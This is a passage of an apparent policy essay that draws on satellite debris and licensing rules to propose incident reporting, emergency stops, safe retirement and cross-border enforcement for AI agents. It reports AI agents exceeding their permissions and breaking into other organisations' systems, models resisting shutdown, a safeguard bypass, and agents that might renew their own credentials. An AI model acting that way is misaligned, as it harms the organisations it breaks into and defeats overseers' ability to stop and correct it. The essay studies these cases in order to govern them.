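Better data would require some agreement on what counts as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues find that definitions differ on whether to include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. The AI Incident Database includes them, while the AI Act and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, define incidents by actual harm. Aviation and other mature industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but no widely used system does so for AI.

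It is also unclear where one incident ends and another begins. The Hugging Face affair could count as a single incident, or as one for each organisation whose systems the agents entered. It could have started with the attack on 11 July, with the first unauthorised internet access in May, or at some point in between. If the same faulty model gives bad advice in 500 hospitals, one office might record one incident while another records 500. A regulator comparing companies or years could then think one was safer only because its incidents were counted differently.

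The forms have similar gaps. A European Commission template asks for an incident's "end date", which might mean the day the company repaired the system or the day the harm to people ended. It initially asks only briefly about causes and leaves the definitive explanation to a final report. The OECD asks for much more detail about causes from the start. Sidhu and colleagues trace these differences to disagreement about what reports are for. A form that identifies events worth investigating can be short, but one meant to explain a failure needs logs, system versions and the agent's permissions at the time.

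Signs of an incident may be spread among a developer, a cloud company and a deployer, and nobody has settled who should combine them. Companies also have no common way to rank incidents by severity. Keeping enough data to explain a failure can mean keeping users' private conversations, and users can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed.

For a first version of a duty on agents, I would not wait for these questions to be settled.

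A regulator can start with a rough definition of an incident and require companies to report when each one happened, the system version and the organisations affected. It can then revise the form after a few hundred reports.

### Frontier developers or everyone

California and New York require only developers of frontier models to report incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argues that this misses much of the danger from agents. A threshold based on training compute reflects how much a model cost to build, so it doesn't account for whether someone has given the model a bank account. Matias and Zhang would base the threshold on an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works.

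Developers of open-weight models can't report incidents they never hear about, which strengthens Matias and Zhang's case for reporting duties along the whole chain of deployment. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the deployer, the cloud company or a victim would be far more likely than the developer to notice. Matias and Zhang also want reporting to be less burdensome, because they think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason not to report.

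The usual objection to broad reporting duties is that they would swamp the regulator with trivial reports. Sidhu and colleagues accept that a wider scope may burden both companies and authorities, especially if people have to read every report. If 100,000 deployments each sent one report a month, the regulator would receive 1.2 million a year. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 200,000 hours, which is full-time work for nearly 120 people. A serious report could easily sit in that queue for as long as OpenAI's email sat in the Australian inbox.

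But minor incidents can together reveal a serious problem. If the same trivial refund error occurs at 3,000 shops in a week, a new model may have a fault. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended choosing thresholds to fit a policy's purpose and revising them as the technology changes. The satellite rules suggest that regulators could spot patterns in minor incidents without reading everything by requiring individual reports of serious events and only totals for near misses.

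If one in every thousand of those 1.2 million events were serious, the regulator would receive 1,200 individual reports a year. Spending a full day on each would take about six people. Software could compare the totals and flag a sudden rise at many companies that use the same model. Companies would interpret "near miss" differently, so the totals would be less reliable than counts of close approaches in orbit. The regulator would therefore need a short list of countable events.

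The furniture retailer might have to report individually any payment above the €200 limit, any use of a system the agent wasn't permitted to use, and any loss above a few thousand euros. It would have 24 hours to send a few lines to the supervisor and the developer, and two weeks to explain the cause. Once a month it would also report the number of refunds that the payment company blocked and the number that employees refused. If the fault seemed to be in the model, the developer would have to tell its other deployers.

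A supervisor of agents could keep reports of near misses confidential, as aviation does. NASA runs a reporting system for the FAA in which pilots and others describe near misses, and it removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can also usually avoid a penalty. The supervisor could offer similar leniency for near misses, but should not extend either protection to serious harm or to a company that hides an incident.

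Someone who uses an open-weight model to commit fraud will not report it, even if the law requires them to. To learn about agents used this way, a supervisor has to rely on victims, banks and cloud companies, and should make it easy for them to report. California's emergency office has to accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers. However, a victim may not know which model was responsible, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

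## Stop agents and retire them safely

A company that reports an incident within an hour may still have no quick way to stop the agent that caused it. Even a stopped agent may have working passwords, copies running elsewhere or a scheduled restart. Space regulators have little experience with emergency stops, but they have worked for decades on disposal, which means getting a satellite out of the way at the end of its life.

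### From 25 years to five

The thin air in low orbit slows a satellite until it falls and burns up. At 400 kilometres this takes roughly a year or two, and at 800 kilometres it can take more than a century. For about twenty years, space agencies recommended that operators leave dead satellites low enough to come down within 25 years. The guideline wasn't binding, but the FCC applied it when deciding on licences.

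By 2020 many of the companies and experts who wrote to the FCC thought 25 years was too long. The FCC's *Space Innovation; Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2024) summarises their reasons. In 25 years a dead satellite would circle the Earth about 135,000 times with nobody steering it, while operators went through five generations of working ones. The guideline had also drawn satellites into the crowded orbits below about 650 kilometres, where they met the limit without effort. But NASA had calculated that a five-year limit would reduce debris by only 10% over 200 years, which it called "not a statistically significant benefit". One critic replied that debris in the lower orbits disappears within decades, so it hardly affects a 200-year total, but it can destroy working satellites in the meantime.

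The FCC sided with the critics in 2022, when its commissioners voted 4–0 for a five-year limit, according to the space news site Payload, and gave companies two years to adapt. The limit applies to satellites that end their mission in or pass through orbits below 2,000 kilometres and then fall back uncontrolled. The five years begin when a satellite can no longer avoid collisions or, if it never could, when it has finished its main job. Read literally, this lets an operator keep an idle satellite in orbit for years before the five-year period begins, as long as the satellite can still avoid collisions.

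Part 100 still requires operators to complete disposal within five years, but now "barring catastrophic failure of satellite components", which matches the rule for geostationary satellites. Some exception was probably unavoidable, because no operator can promise that a part will never fail. But someone then has to decide whether a failure was due to bad luck or bad design, and the regulator may not receive a detailed account of it. The FCC is still asking for comments on whether the twice-yearly safety reports should cover failed disposals.

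### How many satellites come down in time

The European Space Agency checks the results from outside. Its *Annual Space Environment Report* (ESA, 2026) uses tracking data to estimate how long each retired satellite will stay in low orbit. The table shows how well satellites that reached the end of their life from 2020 to 2024 met a five-year limit.

| Mass of satellite | Complied without any action | Complied after a deliberate manoeuvre | Did not comply |
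|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 92% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 10 to 100 kg | 67% | 0.6% | 33% |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 36% | 51% | 12% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 24% | 16% | 59% |

Most of the satellites that did not meet the FCC's limit broke no rule, because the limit did not apply until September 2024 and does not cover every country's satellites. The table still shows what operators do when they are mostly left to themselves. The smallest satellites did well because they flew low enough for air drag to pull them out of orbit. The 51% in the third row is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of those satellites, many of them from large fleets, were already low enough to comply when their operators brought them down.

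The heaviest satellites did worst, although they would produce the most debris in a collision. Operators made no attempt to lower 52% of them, which were too high to comply, and tried but failed to lower another 7% far enough. Among satellites of all sizes that needed a manoeuvre to comply, the yearly success rate ranged from 5% to 65% over the past decade and trended upward.

Many space agencies aim for 90% successful disposal. ESA says this will have to rise to nearly 100%, and its simulations show that debris in low orbit would probably increase even if all launches stopped. ESA's *SDM compliance evolution* reports that the agency is considering a requirement of 93% to 95% for its own future missions.

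These estimates cover only where a satellite ends up. ESA cannot reliably tell from the ground whether an operator has emptied the satellite's fuel tanks and batteries, a step called passivation. Faults in propulsion systems caused 43% of break-ups, including those of rocket stages, in the past ten years, so a satellite in the right disposal orbit can still be dangerous. An agent that has stopped working but kept its passwords poses a similar problem.

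### EchoStar-7

Geostationary satellites are too high for air drag to bring them down, so operators retire them by raising them into a "graveyard" orbit. The television company DISH launched one of these satellites, EchoStar-7, in 2002. According to The Washington Times (2023), it was exempt from the FCC's general minimum disposal height. But in 2012 the FCC approved a plan in which DISH promised to raise the satellite 300 kilometres at the end of its mission and to keep enough fuel to do so. American officials later described this plan in slides published by UNOOSA, the UN's space office.

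DISH expected to make the move in May 2022. In February it found that EchoStar-7 had very little fuel left, and it could raise the satellite by only about 122 kilometres. The international guideline for geostationary satellites is a rise of at least 235 kilometres, plus an allowance for the pressure of sunlight, so DISH raised the satellite at most about half as far as required. In October 2023 DISH admitted liability, accepted a compliance plan and paid $150,000. The FCC (2023) called this its first enforcement action over space debris.

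The satellite was only slightly short of fuel. Raising a geostationary satellite by 300 kilometres takes about as much fuel as holding it in position for three months, so DISH would have needed less than two months' worth for the last 178 kilometres. Three months is only about 1% of a 20-year life. Operators cannot simply read a fuel gauge in weightlessness, so they mostly estimate what is left from what the engines have burned. An error of 2% over the satellite's life could therefore use up the whole reserve without anyone noticing.

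By February 2022 too little fuel was left, and a regulator could only impose a penalty. The time to check was several years earlier, when the satellite was still earning money and DISH could have retired it a few months sooner. A regulator could require operators to report their fuel estimate every year, with a margin of error, and to begin disposal once the low end of the estimate falls to the amount disposal needs. For an agent, the equivalent of reserve fuel is a tested way to shut it down, an up-to-date list of its credentials, and someone with the time and authority to do the work, all of which tend to be in short supply at a company that has just cancelled a project.

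### Revoked licences and missing bonds

The FCC's strongest sanction is to revoke a licence, but an FCC licence only covers the satellite's radio. If the agency revokes it, the satellite stays in orbit and the operator loses permission to send the commands that would bring it down. To remove a satellite, a regulator has to order its disposal and keep the radio link lawful until the operator has finished. Similarly, withdrawing a retailer's permission to run an agent does not shut the agent down. The supervisor needs to specify in the order who must shut it down, by when, and what proof they must send.

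Neither kind of order works on a company that no longer exists. Regulators could cover that case with a disposal bond, which pays out even after a bankruptcy. In 2020 the FCC asked for comments on bonds tied to disposal, but its five-year rule didn't require one. The bond in part 100 covers only deployment, and it shrinks as the fleet grows, even though there are then more satellites to dispose of.

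A disposal bond, by contrast, would be returned satellite by satellite as the company disposed of them. A company that deposited $10,000 for each of 1,000 satellites would start with the same $10 million as under part 100, and would lose $1 million if it left 100 of them behind. Removing even one derelict costs far more than that, so the bond would mainly be an incentive. Bonds make more sense for agents, because shutting down an abandoned one usually takes a few hours of work, which a deposit of a few hundred euros might cover in full.

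### Emergency stop, suspension and retirement

"Switching off" an agent can mean three things. In an emergency stop, someone cuts off the agent's ability to act within seconds, before anyone understands what went wrong, even if that may leave work half done. In a suspension, the company keeps the agent's memory and settings while people investigate, and may start it again. Retirement is permanent, and the company can plan it to allow time to finish open work first.

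In July 2026 OpenAI made an emergency stop by taking offline the internal service that its agents had taken over. But it left out most of the suspension, because it resumed testing two days later, before the leaders responsible understood how the agents were cooperating.

Anthropic had withdrawn two models a month earlier and was more careful about restoring them. According to Perez, the US government ordered the company on 12 June to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because someone had demonstrated a way round the safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the demonstrated method. The restart depended on evidence that this problem was gone, which is a good rule for any suspension.

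The stop was crude, however. Anthropic had no finer control, so it cut off every user, including organisations that were using Mythos 5 and defending important computer systems. Any company whose agents relied on Fable 5 lost them without warning. The furniture retailer could go back to issuing refunds by hand for three weeks, but a hospital or a power company would need a tested fallback that does not depend on the same developer.

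### Who may stop an agent, and on what evidence

*The Law of Stop* argues that lawmakers have thought too much about the stop button and too little about the people around it. Perez asks four questions about any stop: what can be stopped and how, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. These are easy to answer for an escalator, because anyone may press the button and anyone can see the danger. Yet at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, people walked past a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later.

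A system is harder to stop when stopping it is dangerous. Operators of a chemical plant have to shut it down in the right order, and halting one train affects all the others on the line. Agents can combine both difficulties, since other agents may be waiting for their work, and control is divided among the developer, the deployer, cloud companies and tool providers. Perez adds that a capable agent may also work against the stop. Researchers have shown in theory that a system with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off, and in experiments some models have resisted shutdown. Perez also discusses a result by Benavoli and colleagues, who found that a penalty for ignoring a stop command can guarantee obedience only if it is infinitely larger than any reward for the task, so designers would have to rank the command above every other goal.

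The stop should therefore be somewhere the agent cannot reach, for example with the retailer's payment company. Perez distinguishes "hard" stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from "soft" ones, which reduce its permissions or its access to tools. A soft stop is often enough. For example, the retailer could stop the agent from issuing refunds but let it keep answering questions about sofas.

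The evidence needed to stop an agent should also depend on what a mistaken stop would cost. If a pause costs C and a fault would cost H, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is greater than C/H. Suppose pausing refunds for a day costs the retailer €150 in staff time, and a faulty agent could pay out its full daily limit of €3,000. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 5%, so employees shouldn't wait for proof or for a manager. Under the same formula, they would need much stronger evidence to stop an agent that keeps a factory's cooling system running.

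Perez had two language models from rival companies classify about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database to find out how often anyone stops a harmful system. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal authority in cases of fraud, deepfakes or biased scoring, and mostly the technical means in cases involving agents or machines that act physically.

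Mumtaz and colleagues found withdrawals or suspensions in more than half of their cases from the same database, but their sample left out scams and deliberate misuse, where there is often no single system to withdraw. Both studies also miss agents that companies stopped before anyone heard about them, so the share of harmful systems that are stopped is probably higher than either study found.

### What a court order can do

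Courts and agencies already stop dangerous activities, for example by grounding a type of aircraft. Perez finds that they do this reasonably well once harm is visible, especially when it affects many people. They do much worse with small harms that must be stopped before they add up, and with disasters that unfold faster than anyone can assemble a case. A faulty model that overpays refunds by €20 at thousands of shops gives no single shop much reason to sue. In a faster-moving case, Hugging Face could not have told a judge whom to name in an order while OpenAI's agents were inside its systems.

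A court order also binds only people and companies, and they may be unable to carry it out. Perez therefore wants the law to require that the means of stopping an agent be in place beforehand, at every point where someone could halt it. Under this proposal, public authorities would have an emergency power over infrastructure such as cloud computing, and supervisors and outside evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence. Because some stops will still fail, Perez adds a second layer of backup channels, ways to contain and repair the damage, and fallbacks that work without AI.

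Existing law contains little of this. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and seven contain binding requirements to make stopping possible. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but Perez objects that it leaves open who may order a suspension and on what evidence. This objection seems a little harsh, because Article 79 lets national authorities order companies to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system. However, the authority must first evaluate the system, and the company can then have up to 15 working days to act, which is sensible for a faulty appliance but much too long for an agent that is emptying an account.

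An emergency power over cloud companies would work quickly, but its misuse could do great damage. In June the government disclosed no specific national security finding, and Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and that other public models had comparable abilities. A legislature could reduce the risk by making emergency orders expire after, say, 72 hours unless a judge who has seen the evidence extends them.

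### How to retire the refund agent

Suppose the furniture retailer decides to replace its refund agent after two years. Deleting the agent from the company's software would take a minute and leave most of the work undone. A proper retirement has six steps:

1. The retailer halts the agent's tasks. It stops sending new customers to the agent, then lets it finish open refunds or cancels them. Revoking access first could leave a customer with a refund that the shop has recorded but the bank never received.
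2. It revokes every credential the agent holds, including any that the agent created for itself. Some access tokens keep working until they expire, even after the company closes the account behind them, so the payment company should block them as well. If the agent shared a password with other software, the retailer has to change it everywhere.
3. It ends sub-agents and scheduled jobs. A forgotten job that starts a new copy of the agent every Monday would undo the first step, and a sub-agent at another company may have credentials of its own.
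4. It preserves the logs for as long as the conditions of its permission require. It has to copy them before it closes the accounts that store them.
5. It hands over the agent's duties to a named employee or to the new agent, with a list of unresolved complaints. Otherwise customers may go on writing to an address that nobody reads.
6. It confirms that nothing still runs. The payment company checks for attempts to use the old credentials, and the retailer looks for unexplained charges on its cloud bill.

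The last step, confirming that the agent has stopped, takes the longest. ESA usually counts a satellite as retired only after a full calendar year without a manoeuvre, because some operators manoeuvre rarely near the end of a satellite's life. Similarly, an agent with a monthly job could look retired for four weeks between runs. The retailer should keep watching for longer than the longest interval in the agent's schedule before telling the supervisor to close its entry in the register.

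In an emergency, the payment company instead blocks the credentials first, and the retailer sorts out the half-finished refunds afterwards. Staff should still copy the logs before they delete or reset anything, or they may destroy the only record of what went wrong.

### A thousand derelicts, a thousand orphans

If operators successfully dispose of 90% of 10,000 satellites, they leave 1,000 derelicts. Companies that cleanly retire 99.9% of their agents, a failure rate a hundred times lower, would still leave 1,000 orphaned agents if there were a million to retire.

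Reaching 99.9% would also be harder than it sounds. If each agent has ten credentials and a company revokes each one 99.9% of the time, about 1% of its agents will keep at least one. Among a million agents, that is nearly 10,000 orphans.

A derelict satellite endangers everything that crosses its path, and removing it takes another spacecraft. Most orphaned agents would probably do nothing worse than run up a bill, and anyone with the right access could shut them down in minutes. But a thief can use an orphaned agent's credentials without an owner noticing, and the agent may keep paying invoices or answering customers on instructions that are years out of date.

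How long derelict satellites stay in orbit matters as much as how many are added each year. Suppose operators replace the fleet of 10,000 every five years and fail to dispose of 10% of the old satellites, which adds 200 derelicts a year. If each stays up for 25 years, the number in orbit eventually settles at about 5,000. If each comes down within five years, it settles at no more than 1,000.

Companies can arrange something similar for agents by giving them credentials that expire unless a person renews them. If companies retire a million agents a year and orphan 1,000 of them, and each orphan survives for three years, there will be about 3,000 orphans at any time. If credentials expired after 30 days, there would be about 80. ESA's figures for the smallest satellites support this approach, because low orbits removed nine-tenths of them without anyone having to act.

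The drawback of expiry is that a useful agent will stop if the employee who should renew it is on holiday. Reminders and a deputy would prevent most such cases, and an agent that does critical work needs a person ready to take over. The agent must also be unable to renew its own credentials, because an agent with administrator rights might do so to finish its task.

### What nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it everywhere within hours, as Anthropic did in June. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete facial recognition algorithms built from users' pictures. Perez cites this case as one precedent for halting a system. Such an order works if the company knows where all the copies are. Withdrawal is harder, and an order is much less effective, if customers run the model on their own servers or someone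 has stolen it.

Open-weight models are practically impossible to recall. Under the AI Act, recalling a system means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it, and a developer can do none of these with copies that other people have downloaded. It can publish a safer version and ask people to switch, but those who want the dangerous abilities will keep the old one. People also retrain and rename such models, so a search for the original file would miss many modified versions. A supervisor who wants any say over whether a model can be recalled needs that say before publication, just as a launch licence comes before the launch.

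Once a model has been published, control depends mainly on the other things an agent needs. A hosting site can remove the download page, which slows the model's spread but doesn't affect existing copies. Cloud companies can close the accounts of people who run dangerous agents, but they can't stop an agent on a private machine. Banks, email services and tool providers can refuse any agent without valid credentials, including one on a private machine, when it tries to use their services to pay or contact someone. If an agent breaks into systems instead of asking for access, the remaining defence is to fix the weaknesses it exploits, so the developer and the supervisor should warn the likely targets as soon as they know what the model can do.

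## Enforce the duties across borders

A company can ignore a supervisor's refusal by acting in a country where the supervisor has no authority. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies put four satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket, a month after the FCC had refused to license them. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Don't launch these tiny satellites, the FCC said* (2018) thought this might be the first time an American company had operated a satellite without approval.

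### Four satellites too small to track

Swarm planned to connect remote sensors through a fleet of tiny satellites called SpaceBees, each about a quarter the size of a standard 10-centimetre cube. According to Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2019), the company applied in April 2017 for an experimental licence for four SpaceBees and two ground stations, and the FCC refused in December. The FCC doubted that the US military's tracking network could follow such small objects reliably, and other operators can't avoid a satellite if nobody knows where it is. Swarm had anticipated the problem and fitted the satellites with GPS transmitters and radar reflectors. But according to The Space Review's *Unlicensed swarms in space* (2018), the reflectors worked in a radio band that none of the network's tracking radars used, and the FCC considered both aids unproven.

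On 8 January 2018 Swarm applied to launch a different set of satellites. Four days later the Indian rocket carried the four refused ones into orbit, and Swarm communicated with them for more than a week through ground stations in Georgia. The FCC, unaware of this, granted the second application in February, then set that approval aside after it found out in March. Teslarati credits amateur satellite trackers with noticing first. The FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018) states that Swarm admitted the launch only after the agency had discovered it. Investigators also learned of earlier unlicensed radio tests, some of them between a weather balloon and cars driving in Palo Alto.

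In December 2018 Swarm admitted the violations, paid $900,000 and accepted a five-year compliance plan. As Henry reports in *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch* (2018), it had to appoint a compliance director, train its staff and, for three years, tell the FCC before each launch which rocket it would use and where it would launch. The FCC's enforcement staff had negotiated a smaller sum, but the commissioners rejected it. Lawyers quoted in Quartz's *The first illegal satellite launch came with a $900,000 penalty* thought the staff's figure was low because the FCC could hardly point to anyone Swarm had harmed. In the *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*, he called the $900,000 penalty "probably not significant enough to deter future behavior" and expected the bad publicity to deter more.

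Swarm's $900,000 settlement was large for satellite enforcement, at six times what DISH paid over EchoStar-7 and more than a hundred times what R2 Space paid. But the FCC had fined robocallers as much as $120 million in the same year, and Swarm hardly had to stop work. The FCC let it communicate with the four satellites in August, and three new SpaceBees launched with approval on 3 December, before the agency had announced the settlement. The FCC also chose not to hold a hearing on whether Swarm was fit to hold a licence, which could have ended the business. Swarm raised $25 million in February 2019, according to Capacity Media, and SpaceX bought the company in 2021 for an undisclosed price.

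The FCC's original worry turned out to be exaggerated, since commercial radars tracked the SpaceBees consistently. This does little to excuse Swarm, which could not have been sure of it in January, but it helps explain why the FCC was willing to forgive the company.

### Who could have stopped the launch

Swarm needed help from several others to reach orbit, and each of them had a chance to ask about the licence.

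| Who | Why the launch went ahead | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm's managers | They knew of the refusal and ignored it | A compliance director, training and notice before launches |
| The FCC | It refused the licence but did not learn until March that the satellites had flown | A public warning to satellite and launch companies in April 2018 |
| Spaceflight, the broker that booked the launch | It relied on what Swarm told it | It promised to check its customers' licences |
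| The Indian launch provider | It carried the satellites as secondary cargo | The FCC's warning asked launch providers to be ready to remove unlicensed satellites |

Curt Blake, Spaceflight's president, said he had always assumed that people would not launch something without the approvals. The company soon applied its new policy on the December 2018 flight that carried Swarm's three licensed satellites, when another customer could not show that it had an adequate licence. Spaceflight sealed that customer's satellite inside its dispenser, where it will stay until it burns up in the atmosphere, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Move fast and break things,’ satellite edition* (2018). The launch company Rocket Lab also said it would not fly satellites without the relevant approvals.

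The FCC's warning had much less force abroad because the agency has no power over an Indian launch provider. The FCC could only point out that removing a satellite at the last minute might disrupt the whole launch, which gives a provider a practical reason to ask earlier.

The FCC could also have discovered the launch sooner. The tracking company LeoLabs was following the four satellites automatically before anyone realised they were unlicensed. Somebody comparing new objects in orbit with the list of licences might have found the mismatch in January, before the FCC granted Swarm's second application. The Space Review blamed the separation between the agencies that hold tracking data and those that grant licences, and recommended better links between them. A supervisor of AI agents could likewise compare its register with the accounts that cloud and payment companies have opened for agents.

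### Why governments demand insurance

Governments have a financial reason to care about launches like Swarm's. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault. For damage in space, it pays only if it or people it is responsible for were at fault. If an object has several launching states, the victim's country can claim the full amount from any of them.

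If a SpaceBee had damaged another country's satellite through somebody's negligence, that country could have sought compensation from India, which supplied the rocket and the launch site. It might also have had a claim against the United States, but lawyers disagree about whether a state "procures" a launch, and so becomes a launching state, when one of its companies buys a place on a foreign rocket.

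Governments pass this risk on to companies through a right of recourse, which lets a government that has compensated a foreign victim recover the money from the operator. A government can't recover money from a company that has none, so some governments also require insurance, as the UN General Assembly suggested. Austria normally requires cover of at least €60 million per claim. In the United States, the FAA calculates how much insurance a launch needs to cover all but very unlikely losses, up to $500 million. In 1988 Congress arranged for the government to help pay claims above the insured amount. The American insurance requirement covers launch and re-entry but not the years a satellite spends in orbit.

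In practice, this incentive is weaker than the treaties suggest. The only well-known claim arose in 1978, when a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada asked for about C$6 million and settled for C$3 million. For a collision in orbit, the victim has to prove fault, which is difficult when there are few binding traffic rules to break. A government could reasonably conclude that it will probably never have to pay.

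### How states compete for operators

A space company, by contrast, brings jobs and investment straight away. Britain used to make satellite operators indemnify the government without limit. Companies complained that this put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, and in 2015 Britain began capping the indemnity, usually at €60 million for an ordinary mission. The change may well have been sensible, since a small company can't pay more than it has, whatever it promises. But it also moved part of the risk to British taxpayers to keep an industry in the country.

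Companies can also choose which country licenses them. In its April 2018 warning, the FCC said that a satellite authorised by another country needs no FCC approval if all its ground stations are outside the United States. Operators commonly consider several countries early in a project, but the FCC advised launch providers to be careful with a customer who starts looking for a new regulator shortly before launch. It explained that such a search can result from "significant underlying regulatory issues" (Henry, *FCC Issues Warning in Wake of Swarm's Unauthorized Launch*, 2018).

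Swarm could perhaps have flown legally under another government's license, but it would have had to give up its ground stations in Georgia. The FCC has power over foreign operators mainly because it controls their access to American customers. O'Rielly wrote that anyone who wants to serve the US market must follow the agency's rules.

More than one government can also check the same satellite. New Zealand permitted 72 SpaceBees in June 2021, and *Permitting Decision Summary* (2021), from its business ministry, MBIE, lists the tests. The minister had to be satisfied that Swarm would take all reasonable steps to operate safely, that it had an adequate plan for debris, and that the mission was consistent with New Zealand's international obligations. The minister could still have refused in the national interest. New Zealand doesn't appear to have licensed lightly to win business. Had the launching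 country done a similar review in 2018, officials would probably have asked about the American licence.

### The EU Space Act

The European Commission proposed the EU Space Act in June 2025 to replace differing national laws with common rules on safety, cybersecurity and sustainability. If every member state must impose the same duties, a company gains less by moving to the state with the lightest rules.

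The Act is still a proposal. On 29 May 2026 ministers decided that it was not ready for adoption, as de Selding reports in *EU Council, as expected, sends proposed EU Space Act back*. They had not settled how to treat military systems, satellites with both civil and military uses, or foreign operators doing business in Europe. The Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026) also lists the overall governance arrangements as unresolved. According to Agence Europe, Andrius Kubilius, the EU's commissioner for space, wanted identical technical duties for satellites with both uses, so that nobody could use the military exemption to avoid the rules. He hoped for an agreement in the second half of 2026.

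In November the European Parliament's industry committee backed its version of the EU Space Act by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, and supported opening negotiations with the member states. The committee tightened the terms for foreign operators, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). Foreign operators could enter the European market if the EU judged their home country's rules equivalent and that country admitted European operators. Each equivalence decision would last four years and could be extended once, by a year. *US Sends Team to Challenge Proposed EU Space Act Over Extraterritorial Reach* (Faleti, 2026) reports that American officials have objected to the Act's reach beyond Europe.

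The European Parliament's draft report, summarised on its *EU space law* page, would also make member states recognise each other's authorisations, which would save companies a lot of duplicate paperwork. But even if every member state had identical rules, a government could still attract operators by checking less, and the others would have to accept the satellites it approved. I think mutual recognition should come with some power for the EU to inspect the national authorities.

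### Fines for agents

If a treaty like the Liability Convention covered AI agents, Australia could have claimed compensation from the United States for any damage from the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, and the US government would have had a reason to make OpenAI carry insurance. Currently, a country whose systems are attacked by a foreign AI agent has to rely on its own criminal and civil law, or on whatever the developer's home state chooses to do.

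Governments can still fine companies that do business in their territory, but the maximum amounts differ enormously.

| Law | Who can face the fine | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Any company that breaks a ban | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher |
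| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Providers and deployers | The same, but for small companies whichever is lower |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For a developer with sales of $50 billion a year, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum of $1 million equals less than eleven minutes of those sales. Neither American maximum depends on the company's size, so a fine that might worry a newcomer would be negligible for an established developer.

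The European rules may soon face a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the EU's AI Office was already looking into OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after their agents had hacked other companies. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal probes could open this month and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Constantin adds that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches, partly because some of the models were internal and the attack on Hugging Face came just before the Commission could enforce the duties on developers.

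### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a company that thinks only about money if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes the violation, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

Swarm paid a $900,000 penalty for launching without permission. If it had expected a 50% chance of being caught, the expected penalty would have been $450,000. A start-up with ten engineers who each cost $200,000 a year spends that much in about twelve weeks, so the launch was worth the risk if it saved Swarm more than three months of waiting. If it saved a year, or $2 million, a $900,000 penalty would not have been enough to deter Swarm even if it was certain to be caught. At a 50% chance, the FCC would have needed a penalty above $4 million.

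The engineers and their pay are invented, and the formula leaves out other costs. Swarm lost its place on a Rocket Lab flight in April 2018 when the FCC withdrew the second authorisation, and it must have spent a lot on lawyers. O'Rielly bet that publicity would add enough to these costs to deter violations. I doubt it did in Swarm's case, because investors put in $25 million within two months of the settlement. Publicity may have worked better on other companies, and it certainly worked on Spaceflight.

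American officials' slides published by UNOOSA list only three recent satellite enforcement cases, from 2018, 2019 and 2023. The list could be short because most companies obey or because the FCC misses most violations. The first explanation is plausible because satellites are fairly easy to see. It would be much less plausible for AI agents, since one of the break-ins by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for seven months, even by Anthropic.

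If a supervisor detects only 5% of violations, a penalty must be more than 20 times the gain to deter them. California's $1 million penalty would then deter only gains below $50,000, perhaps a few weeks of one AI researcher's pay. The EU's maximum fine could in theory deter much larger gains, but courts are unlikely to approve an enormous fine for a minor failure merely because most such failures go undetected. Raising a penalty beyond everything a small company owns also adds no deterrence. It would usually be better to raise the chance of detection through inspections, incident reports and protection for employees who speak up.

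### Lawsuits and subpoenas

American governments have also used older laws that apply to all companies. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. One of the state's own officials had said that the incident did not meet the threshold for a report under SB 53. A lawsuit can address harm that the drafters of an AI law did not foresee, but a court may take years to decide what a company should have done.

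Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, from Tech Policy Press, describes allegations that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. These cases are mostly about conversations rather than agents, but they could still help a supervisor of agents if the courts accept that a company's public statements about safety create duties.

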